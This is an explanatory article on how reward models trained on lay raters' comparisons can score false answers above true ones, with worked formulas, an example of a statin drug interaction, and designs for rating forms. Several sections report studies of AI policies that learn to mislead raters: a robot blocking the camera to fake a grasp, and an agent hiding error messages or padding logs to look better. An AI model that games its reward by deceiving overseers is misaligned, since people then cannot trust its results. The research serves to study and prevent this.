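# Reward models trained on the ratings of non-experts

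## How ratings become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Its developers train it on ratings people have already given. It can then take any question and answer and return a single number, the score. Developers use the score in place of a person's judgement to choose among several answers or to train another language model, because asking a person about every answer would cost far too much. The raters are often contractors with no expertise in the subject of the question. For many questions their lack of expertise does little harm, but it causes problems when a false answer and a true one look alike.

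Suppose a patient takes simvastatin for cholesterol, and their doctor has just prescribed clarithromycin for a chest infection. The patient asks a language model whether they can keep taking both, and the model produces three answers.

- "Chest infections are more common in winter. Washing your hands often helps to prevent them."
- "Yes, carry on with your statin as normal. The antibiotic clears the infection and the statin lowers your cholesterol, so they do not get in each other's way. Remember to finish the whole course."
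- "No. Stop the simvastatin until you have finished the clarithromycin. The antibiotic raises the amount of simvastatin in your blood, which can damage your muscles."

Anyone can see that the first answer ignores the question. The "No" is correct. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions between macrolides and statins*, a patient who has to take clarithromycin must stop simvastatin during the course. Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions*, from the UK medicines regulator, rules out the combination because it can damage muscle. Clarithromycin blocks CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, and this raises the body's exposure to simvastatin roughly tenfold, according to *A population-based analysis of the risk of drug interaction*.

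The "Yes" is false, but a reader can't tell that from its wording alone. The same answer would be right if the patient took rosuvastatin, another statin, which the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service lets patients continue. A lay rater choosing between the "Yes" and the "No" can judge only by tone, length and confidence, and may well prefer the "Yes" because it is reassuring and doesn't require the patient to do anything.

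Some evidence suggests that people do judge medical answers this way. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), lay participants could not tell doctors' answers from an AI system's. In the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The AI answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

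### From comparisons to a score

Learning from human preferences began with robots and video games. By 2012, several groups had tried it on small control problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to neural networks, and already described the preferences as "non-expert". Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements. A backflip is easy to recognise, though hard to define in code, and the clip shows nearly everything needed to judge it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training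 language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a wide range of instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

Most later descriptions follow the InstructGPT procedure. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test that measured sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful text, rather than expertise in a subject such as pharmacology. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a first *policy*, meaning the language model that writes the answers.

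For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons with little extra work. But the pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training prevented this.

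The reward model began as a language model trained on the contractors' sample answers. The researchers removed its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the model to output a single number for each pair of prompt and answer. It therefore started with what the language model had learned about text, and it learned from the comparisons which answers raters favoured.

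In the last step, the policy wrote answers to 31,000 prompts that had no ratings, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the model it started from. A developer can also use the score as a filter without changing the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and an abstention threshold makes the system reply "I don't know" when the score is too low.

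What turns a pile of comparisons into a score is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the question, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores. The left side is the probability that a rater picks A. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 point for A gives 73%, 2 points 88% and 3 points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

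Nobody knows the scores in advance. Training finds them by lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the choices that raters actually made:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

In this formula, A is the answer the rater preferred and B the one the rater rejected. N is the number of comparisons, Σ is the sum over them, log is the natural logarithm, and θ is the reward model's adjustable parameters, which determine every score r. A comparison adds only 0.13 to the sum if the preferred answer leads by 2 points, but 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, and training then pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. Where raters disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer. If 73 raters in 100 prefer one answer, that gap is log(73/27), or about 1 point.

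The formula is still used with newer models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls it the basis of the most common reward-model objective. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training a reward model in the same way, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model and making one pass over the human preference data.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged 0. Because raters compare answers to the same question, the loss also does not determine whether an answer that scores 2 on one question is better than an answer that scores 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats a reward model as a proxy and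 warns against reading its raw score as an absolute value.

Raters also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring option at 95%, however large the gap in scores. This assumption suits lapses of attention, which can favor either option, but not a mistaken belief that most raters share, such as the belief that an antibiotic and a cholesterol pill cannot interfere with each other. Ratings based on such a belief are consistent, so the reward model learns from them as it would from correct ratings.

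### Three rewards and two gaps

Neither formula has a term that represents truth. Stiennon and colleagues carefully describe their reward model as predicting the log odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use three separate rewards to distinguish truth from human judgment.

The *true reward* is whether the answer is correct. Establishing this usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for everyday training. The *human reward* is the rating that human raters give the answer, typically with one person rating it under a time limit. The *trained reward* is the score the reward model gives the answer. All three are low for the off-topic answer about chest infections, and all three may be high for the correct "No". The false "Yes" has a true reward of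 zero but quite possibly a high human reward, in which case a reward model that accurately predicts human ratings will also give it a high trained reward.

The gap between the human and the trained reward is an ordinary prediction problem, and developers can measure it by testing the reward model on ratings it has not seen. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues picked the answer a contractor had preferred 72.4% of the time for contractors whose ratings were in the training data, and 69.6% of the time for a group left out of it. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. More ratings or a larger model can narrow this gap, but they can also hide disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many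 people gives one score that depends on whose comparisons went in and how the developers sampled them.

The other gap is between the true reward and the human reward, and collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't narrow it. Wen and colleagues measured it roughly by having students with Python experience judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with the programs' actual correctness at only 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement). The verdicts correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether a program passed its two simplest tests, which the researchers used as a quick substitute for human judgement. The students had relevant training and could run the code, so one would expect the gap to be wider for laypeople judging answers about pharmacology.

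### Clearly wrong answers and hidden errors

The gap between the true reward and the human reward varies with the kind of fault. A *clearly wrong answer* has a fault that the rater can see with the knowledge, time and material at hand, such as being off-topic, incoherent, self-contradictory or absurd. A *hidden error* is a fault that the rater cannot see under the same conditions. Both definitions depend on the rater's situation as well as the answer, so a fault can move from one category to the other when that situation changes.

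Knowledge moves it most obviously. To a pharmacist the "Yes" about simvastatin is a clearly wrong answer.

Raters' accuracy also depends on how much time they have. Wen and colleagues gave people a story of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. The raters had three minutes for each choice and misjudged 41% to 43% of them, where guessing would have got 50% wrong. The researchers measured this before training the policy on any reward. The answer key came from panels of three to five people who read the same stories with no time limit, so most of what the hurried raters missed was in the text.

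The material given to raters also matters, and a developer can often improve it. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, a short page in plain language, lists clarithromycin among the medicines to mention to a doctor when taking simvastatin, and warns of muscle damage. With this page, a lay rater needs no pharmacology to see that "carry on as normal" cannot be right. OpenAI had the same problem in 2017 with a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth, which made the error visible.

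A fact missing from a reward model's input cannot affect its score. In the story experiment of Wen and colleagues, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), object that such a reward model can reward only arguments that sound good. They repeated the training but gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, and the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept their other changes but gave the reward model no story and the policy a truncated one, accuracy stayed close to guessing. The test shows that a reward model can fail because it lacks a document its developers could have supplied, but it does not separate the effect on the reward model from the effect on the policy. They also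 did not repeat the part with human raters.

A better policy also raises the share of errors that are hidden, because it produces fewer clearly wrong answers. Stiennon and colleagues noted in 2020 that the made-up facts in their models' summaries were fairly easy to spot, and they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler.

Ratings from non-experts can therefore set a useful minimum standard for answers, without ranking the answers above it by truth. If nearly all raters place both the "Yes" and the "No" above the remark about winter infections, the reward model learns to score that remark well below the other two. If the raters then split evenly between "Yes" and "No", the loss is lowest when those two have the same score. If they lean towards the reassuring answer, which is false, it scores higher.

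Even the minimum standard depends on how answers look to the raters, so a true answer can fall below it. Drug Safety Update advises patients on simvastatin to avoid grapefruit juice, in the same table that rules out clarithromycin. A rater who has never heard of that interaction could easily mistake the warning for nonsense.

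## Writing the rating task for people without expertise

A rater who doesn't know that grapefruit interacts with some medicines may mark down a true warning about it because the form has no "I don't know" option. Developers can fix this without hiring better-informed raters, because they decide what raters must judge and what they can leave unanswered.

### Skipping

In December 2024, Google stopped letting the people who rate its Gemini chatbot skip tasks because they lacked the necessary expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Before the change, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*. The new guidelines, which TechCrunch saw and reported first, included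 the sentence "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the subject. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they could still skip a task only if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms.

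One contractor objected that skipping was meant "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. On that account, the ratings were used to evaluate Gemini rather than to train a reward model, though a skewed evaluation can still lead a company to keep the wrong version of its model.

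Google's reply is a good one if the rating form has separate boxes for qualities such as readability and relevance, because a layperson can tell whether an answer about cardiology is readable and on topic. If the form ends in one overall score, neat formatting raises the score of a false answer, and the note about missing expertise has no effect unless somebody acts on it. In its statement, Google did not say which kind of form its contractors used.

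The contractor's objection also holds only if someone better qualified receives the skipped task. If skipped questions drop out of the data, the reward model is trained on few comparisons about cardiology and has to score those answers using what it learned from other topics. Raters also have to notice when they don't know enough to judge an answer. Many people would answer a plainly worded question like "Can I keep taking both?" without suspecting that it calls for a pharmacist.

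### Separate questions

DeepMind had built a rating task with separate boxes two years earlier, for Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web searches. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 short rules and asked raters about each one separately. Some rules, such as staying on topic, making sense and not repeating oneself, need no special knowledge to check. The plausibility rule forbade statements that are "obviously false", which is about as much as a layperson can check.

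For each conversation, a rater saw one of these rules and tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it. The rater then rated the chatbot's behavior on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers collected 14,576 such conversations and used them to train a reward model to estimate the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation.

The researchers also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. In 1,078 conversations, raters tried to make the chatbot break either one specific rule or a single general rule against harmful statements. Two further raters then judged each conversation against each rule. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.37 on whether a conversation broke the general rule, and 0.53 on whether it broke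 any of the specific harm rules.

The reward model also did better with specific rules. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a model with the rules as input ranked the two correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The two models also differed in how they produced their output, so the rules may not account for the whole gap. Neither comparison involved factual truth, where a more specific question does not give raters knowledge they lack.

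Sparrow's raters also gave an overall preference by picking the best of several replies. Before picking, they marked whether each reply was plausible and, where the chatbot showed a web source, whether the source supported the reply. Raters had made the same two judgments for GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system. The training reward combined the preference score with the average score on the rules.

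One weakness of this combination was that many of the people who picked the best reply had never done the rule task. Glaese and colleagues suspect that these people unknowingly chose replies that broke rules. People who tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations, but training did not reduce violations of the rule against giving medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was also due to other factors, including a shortage of data on that rule and search results that made medical claims look convincing.

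Two smaller features of the preference task suit raters without expertise particularly well. The researchers added a random reply from elsewhere in the data to every comparison, which taught the reward model to score off-topic replies low without giving the raters more work. Raters could also mark all the replies in a comparison as poor, and training pushed the scores of such replies below zero, which gives the scale a rough zero point.

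*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also recommends splitting a vague criterion such as "high quality" into "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". If a form has to include an overall judgement, the paper suggests telling raters how to weigh its parts, for example by putting accuracy before fluency. But lay raters cannot judge whether a medical answer is accurate, and if they have to rate its accuracy anyway, they will probably go by its fluency.

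### "Cannot judge"

In a forced comparison, the data record that a rater preferred A to B but not why, so a guess looks the same as an informed choice. Suppose 100 raters compare the false "Yes" and the true "No" about simvastatin. Twenty know something about the interaction, and 18 of them choose the "No". The other 80 know nothing about it, and 56 of them prefer the reassuring "Yes". The "No" then gets 42 of the 100 choices, and the loss is lowest when it scores about 0.3 points below the false answer. If the 80 can tick "cannot judge" and the developer leaves out their ratings, the count is 18 to 2 in favor of the "No", and the loss is lowest when it scores 2.2 points above the false answer.

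In this invented example, the option is not enough if only 30 of the 80 realise that they are guessing and the other 50 lean towards the "Yes" as before. The false answer then still leads, by 37 to 33. A "cannot judge" box removes doubt from the data, but not mistaken beliefs that raters hold with confidence.

"Cannot judge" also needs to be a separate option from "equally good". A tie is a judgement about the answers, and training on it pulls their scores together. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They trained on the ties and discarded the pairs marked impossible to compare. Glaese and colleagues likewise discarded ratings that raters marked "unsure" on a rule.

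Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to count discarded answers, since a high rate may point to an ambiguous item, an unclear criterion or, on a factual question, the need for an expert. They also advise against penalising raters who use the option, which a developer would do by paying only for completed comparisons.

### Screening, time and hidden use of AI

Glaese and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the UK who had at least an undergraduate degree. Raters first worked through five to ten practice tasks with explanations, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Even then, raters who picked the best of three replies agreed only 67% of the time, excluding ties. Such checks exclude people who have misunderstood the instructions, but would not exclude someone who understands them and knows nothing about the subject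 being discussed, such as statins.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in their ratings. They suggest measuring inconsistency by showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeated ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Developers also control how much time raters have. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that they set a realistic limit, look into ratings that arrive unusually fast and avoid paying in a way that punishes careful work. Companies don't always do this. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposted a Guardian report on the GlobalLogic raters who work on Google's AI products. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters", and one rater's time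 for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. Halving the time hides some errors that a rater could otherwise have found, for example by looking up an interaction.

Raters under pressure may also hand the work to a chatbot. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a 404 Media report, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which puts the workforce on such projects at more than ten thousand. Contractors may not use AI for their ratings, and two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor admitted to using AI, explaining that they had "needed a little boost". Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The report shows that this happens but gives no rate.

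The contractors who review other people's work check for AI use by looking for repetitive wording, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast completion. They are instructed not to use AI detectors, which are considered unreliable, and not to reveal what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide it. Most of these signs appear only in written comments, so when a rater just clicks on an answer, speed is the main clue.

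On the simvastatin question, a chatbot might well give a better verdict than the rater who consulted it, but the developer would then be recording the chatbot's verdict as a human rating. If the model that writes the answers makes the same mistakes as the chatbot, raters who rely on the chatbot will approve those mistakes, and the developer will have no reason to suspect it.

A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Repeating items would expose the random choices, since a rater who chooses randomly between two answers contradicts themselves about half the time. But a rater who always picks the worst answer is consistent and would pass this check. To catch them, a developer needs to compare their ratings with other raters' or include questions with known answers.

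### Inconsistent raters and shared mistakes

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a rating always expresses a preference. Their position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, they found that one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

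Ghafouri and colleagues tested how such ratings affect a majority verdict using *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 15,000 ratings by 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts are. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how the person rated. They then split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

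Removing the less consistent half of the raters flipped the majority verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. The paper's headline figure is 18.6%, which seems to add in the 11 prompts that flipped when the more consistent half was removed instead. The 13-point shift that the paper reports in the average harm score is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

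The ratio can also make a careful rater look inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to harmful, so a rater may have good reason to give two prompts on the same theme very different scores. Harm ratings also have no answer key, so the experiment cannot show which half of the raters was closer to the truth. It does show that the choice of raters can change the label, at least with five raters for each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters produces a better reward model.

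Even a perfectly consistent rater can be wrong every time, and so can a group of raters who all agree. Suppose that two raters choose between a true and a false answer, and that each independently picks the true one with probability p. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This gives 82% agreement whether p is 90% or 10%. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would fit a p of 84% or 16%, though this is only an illustration because they were judging overall quality rather than truth. A developer cannot tell from an agreement figure which of the two values applies. The higher one is far more likely across a whole dataset, but the lower one may well apply to questions where a popular belief is false.

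Removing raters who disagree with the majority can therefore exclude those who know the most. If most raters prefer the reassuring "Yes" about simvastatin, the one who disagrees may be the only pharmacist in the group. It is safer to check raters with questions that an expert has already answered, if the questions cover settled facts, since experts disagree as well. The questions should include some false answers that sound right, because raters who spot every absurd answer may still accept most of the plausible ones.

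### A form for one medical question

A form for the patient who takes simvastatin and has just received clarithromycin could look like this. Raters answer each item "yes", "no" or "cannot judge", and can also answer "partly" on the item about the NHS page. The entries show the answer expected from an attentive lay rater, then the one expected from a pharmacist.

| Item | "Infections are more common in winter" | "Yes, carry on" | "No. Stop the simvastatin" | Who answers |
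|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the patient's question? | No | Yes | Yes | Lay rater |
| Does it make sense, without contradicting itself? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lay rater |
| Is it easy to follow? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lay rater |
| Could it be true, as far as you can tell? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lay rater |
| Does the attached NHS page support it? | Not needed | No | Partly | Lay rater, if there is a page |
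| Is its claim about the two medicines true? | Not needed | No | Yes | Pharmacist; lay rater leaves blank |
| Is the advice safe to follow? | Not needed | No | Yes | Pharmacist; lay rater leaves blank |

The remark about winter fails the first item, so the pharmacist never has to see it. The other two answers look identical on the first four items.

The lay rater can tell the answers apart by using the NHS page's warning about clarithromycin. The page only partly supports the "No" because it does not tell the patient to stop taking simvastatin. Without the page, the rater leaves that item blank too.

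When a rater leaves an answer blank, the data has to record it as blank. If the developer's software converts it to a "no" or to the middle of a scale, the reward model learns from a judgement the rater didn't make.

The form doesn't ask for an overall preference. A developer who wants lay raters to compare answers can ask them which is easier to read, and use their responses to train a separate style score. The pharmacist can choose the better answer overall.

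## What the reward model learns when raters cannot tell

On this form, a lay rater can leave judging whether an answer is true to the pharmacist, but lay raters don't have that option when a developer only asks them which of two answers is better. The gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers then depends on the share of raters who pick the better one.

### From votes to a score gap

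Let p be the share of raters who pick the better answer, and d the score of that answer minus the score of the other. Averaged over many ratings of the pair, the loss is

L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

The first term comes from the raters who picked the better answer and the second from everyone else. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p, so the loss falls while σ(d) is below p, rises once it is above, and is lowest where the two are equal. Solving σ(d) = p for d gives

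d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose 95% of raters prefer the correct "No" about simvastatin to the remark about winter infections. The "No" then scores ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, points higher. If raters can't tell whether the "No" or the false "Yes" is right and guess evenly, those two answers score the same. If 60% prefer the "Yes" because it is reassuring, the false answer scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, points higher.

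Two true answers of equal quality also end up with a gap of 0, so the scores don't distinguish them from a pair on which everyone guessed. At a gap of 0, even a weak preference for something else decides the order. For instance, in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that favoured longer answers, and it predicted crowdworkers' choices correctly 52% of the time. By the formula, that accuracy corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 points. This is too small to put an off-topic answer ahead of a relevant one, but it is enough to put the longer of two plausible answers first when they are otherwise tied.

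Developers rarely collect many ratings of the same pair, so the reward model learns from ratings of similar pairs. Suppose raters pick the true answer 80% of the time on one group of medical questions, but only 20% of the time on an equally large group where a popular belief is false. A reward model that cannot tell the groups apart learns the average, 50%, which gives a gap of 0 between the scores of the true and false answers in both groups. A more capable model learns a gap of 1.39 where raters are mostly right and −1.39 where they are mostly wrong. It predicts ratings better, but it also scores false answers above true ones where raters hold the popular belief.

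### How many informed raters it takes

Some lay raters will happen to know about the interaction. If q is their share, a is how often they pick the true answer, and g is how often the others do, then

p = qa + (1 − q)g

With a = 0.9 and g = 0.4, this simplifies to p = 0.4 + 0.5q.

| Share of informed raters (q) | Share picking the true answer (p) | Lead of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
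| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

If informed raters pick the true answer 90% of the time and the others pick it 40% of the time, the reward model scores the true answer higher once more than 20% of raters are informed. In general, this threshold is q = (0.5 − g)/(a − g), where a is how often informed raters pick the true answer and g is how often the others do. It depends heavily on how badly a popular belief misleads the others. If they pick the true answer only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to a third. If they guess evenly, one informed rater in twenty is enough to put the true answer ahead, though only by 0.08 points.

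### Random error and shared mistakes

More ratings help when raters make mistakes independently and are more likely to be right than wrong. If each rater's chance p of picking the true answer is 60%, a majority of 25 raters picks it about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time. If p is 40%, the majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time and the majority of 101 about 2%. Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of p more precise, but if p is below one half, that estimate reflects a mistaken belief.

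Random error shrinks the gap between two scores but doesn't reverse it unless more than half of the ratings flip. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs in alignment datasets can be noisy. If 40% of the ratings in the comparison with the winter remark flipped at random, the "No" would still score higher, but the share preferring it would fall from 95% to 59% and its lead from 2.94 points to 0.36.

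Several methods estimate how reliable each rater is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. They usually add a factor c to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(c · (r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

A rater who guesses has a c of 0, a careful rater has a high c, and a rater who deliberately picks the worse answer has a negative c. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* estimates the scores and each rater's reliability together from the comparisons alone. It names limited knowledge and careless work done for money as causes of unreliability. *Efficient Bayesian Inference* (2025) does something similar with a Bayesian model that also allows for raters who rush or lose focus.

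This works well against people who click at random, because their choices fit no set of scores, but it cannot identify a shared mistake. If every score and every c changes sign, the probabilities stay exactly the same, so the comparisons cannot distinguish a group where most raters are right and a few are perverse from the reverse. The method has to assume that most raters are reliable. In a group that mostly believes the false "Yes", it would give the lone pharmacist a low or even negative c.

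A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes modelling raters' knowledge and judgement explicitly. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula according to how well a rater's feedback is expected to match what the rater really values. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to characteristics such as factuality than existing methods did.

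A developer could make such an adjustment by letting c depend on the question as well as the rater, with a value near 1 for "Does this answer the question?" and near 0 for a comparison that requires knowledge of pharmacology. When c is 0, the comparison has no effect on the scores, as if the rater had ticked "cannot judge". The developer has to get these values from a source other than the disputed comparisons, such as questions with known answers. A small positive c only weakens the effect of a false belief. If 60% of raters prefer the "Yes", the comparison still pushes its score above that of the "No", and correcting the direction requires knowing what the raters believed.

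### Raters who see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what an AI system has done. In their model, a rater looks at an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater then compares two observations by their expected value:

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

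P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β · (V(o) − V(o′)))

Here, s is one possible course of events, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. G(s) is how much the rater would value s if they knew it had happened. The sum is over all possible courses of events, and β sets how consistently the rater picks the option with the higher expected value.

Ordinary reward-model training leaves out the rater's belief and treats V as if it were G. Lang and colleagues prove that this training recovers V, up to a constant, with unlimited comparisons and if the same events always produce the same observation. The reward model therefore learns how good things look to the rater, and the policy that scores highest is the one whose results look best.

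In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, and can use a setting that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. A rater who considers hiding unlikely prefers the empty log to a visible error, so hiding errors raises the score. They call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more.

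Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose, for example, that an agent installs the NumPy library successfully, which leaves no message by default, and the rater suspects that it skipped the installation. The agent can then score higher by printing a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating its performance. They prove that a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to the rater.

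The proof assumes a single rater with fixed values whose choices follow the formula. Lang and colleagues admit that people do not choose this way, but expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

The same ratings can support a different conclusion if the developer knows what the raters believed. Suppose raters care only about truth, and think there is a 60% chance that the "Yes" about simvastatin is true and a 40% chance that the "No" is. The expected values then differ by 0.2 · (T − F), where T is the value of a true answer and F that of a false one. If 60% of raters choose the "Yes", it leads by 0.41 points, and with β set to 1, T − F is about 2 points. So these raters value truth highly, even though most of them chose the false answer. A developer who also knew that the "No" was true could score it about 2 points above the "Yes".

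If the raters think that both answers are equally likely to be true, the difference in expected value is zero whatever T and F are, and the ratings say nothing about how much truth matters to them. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfectly known belief, the ratings determine G only up to a constant and a set of functions that they call the *ambiguity*:

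ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to G that averages to zero under the rater's belief, for every observation. The second, im Γ, contains the changes that could result from assigning rewards to individual states. Adding a function from both sets to G changes what the rater values but doesn't change any ratings. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that puts an enormous value on suppressing errors fits the ratings as well as a sensible one.

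Lang and colleagues ran four small tests of this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary training never produced the best policy, while training that took the beliefs into account produced it in three of the four tests. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory did not determine the answer in that case. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if no ambiguity remains.

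Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log file. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. The true value of a program is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. The rating is calculated with the same multipliers, but from the features the rater believes the program has. A simplifying assumption is that the rater can give this value as a number.

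Suppose a rater gives 1 to a valid program because they missed its vulnerability. If they never notice a vulnerability in any program, the developer cannot tell from the ratings how much they mind one, and even a reward function that favours vulnerabilities would fit. But if they notice the vulnerability in just one other valid program and rate it −3, the developer can infer that a vulnerability lowers the rating by 4 points. A developer who knows that the rater missed the vulnerability in the first program can then correct its rating from 1 to −3.

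More generally, Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features raters believed they saw in the rated outputs. For medical answers, this means raters must sometimes recognise a dangerous interaction, perhaps because an attached page describes it.

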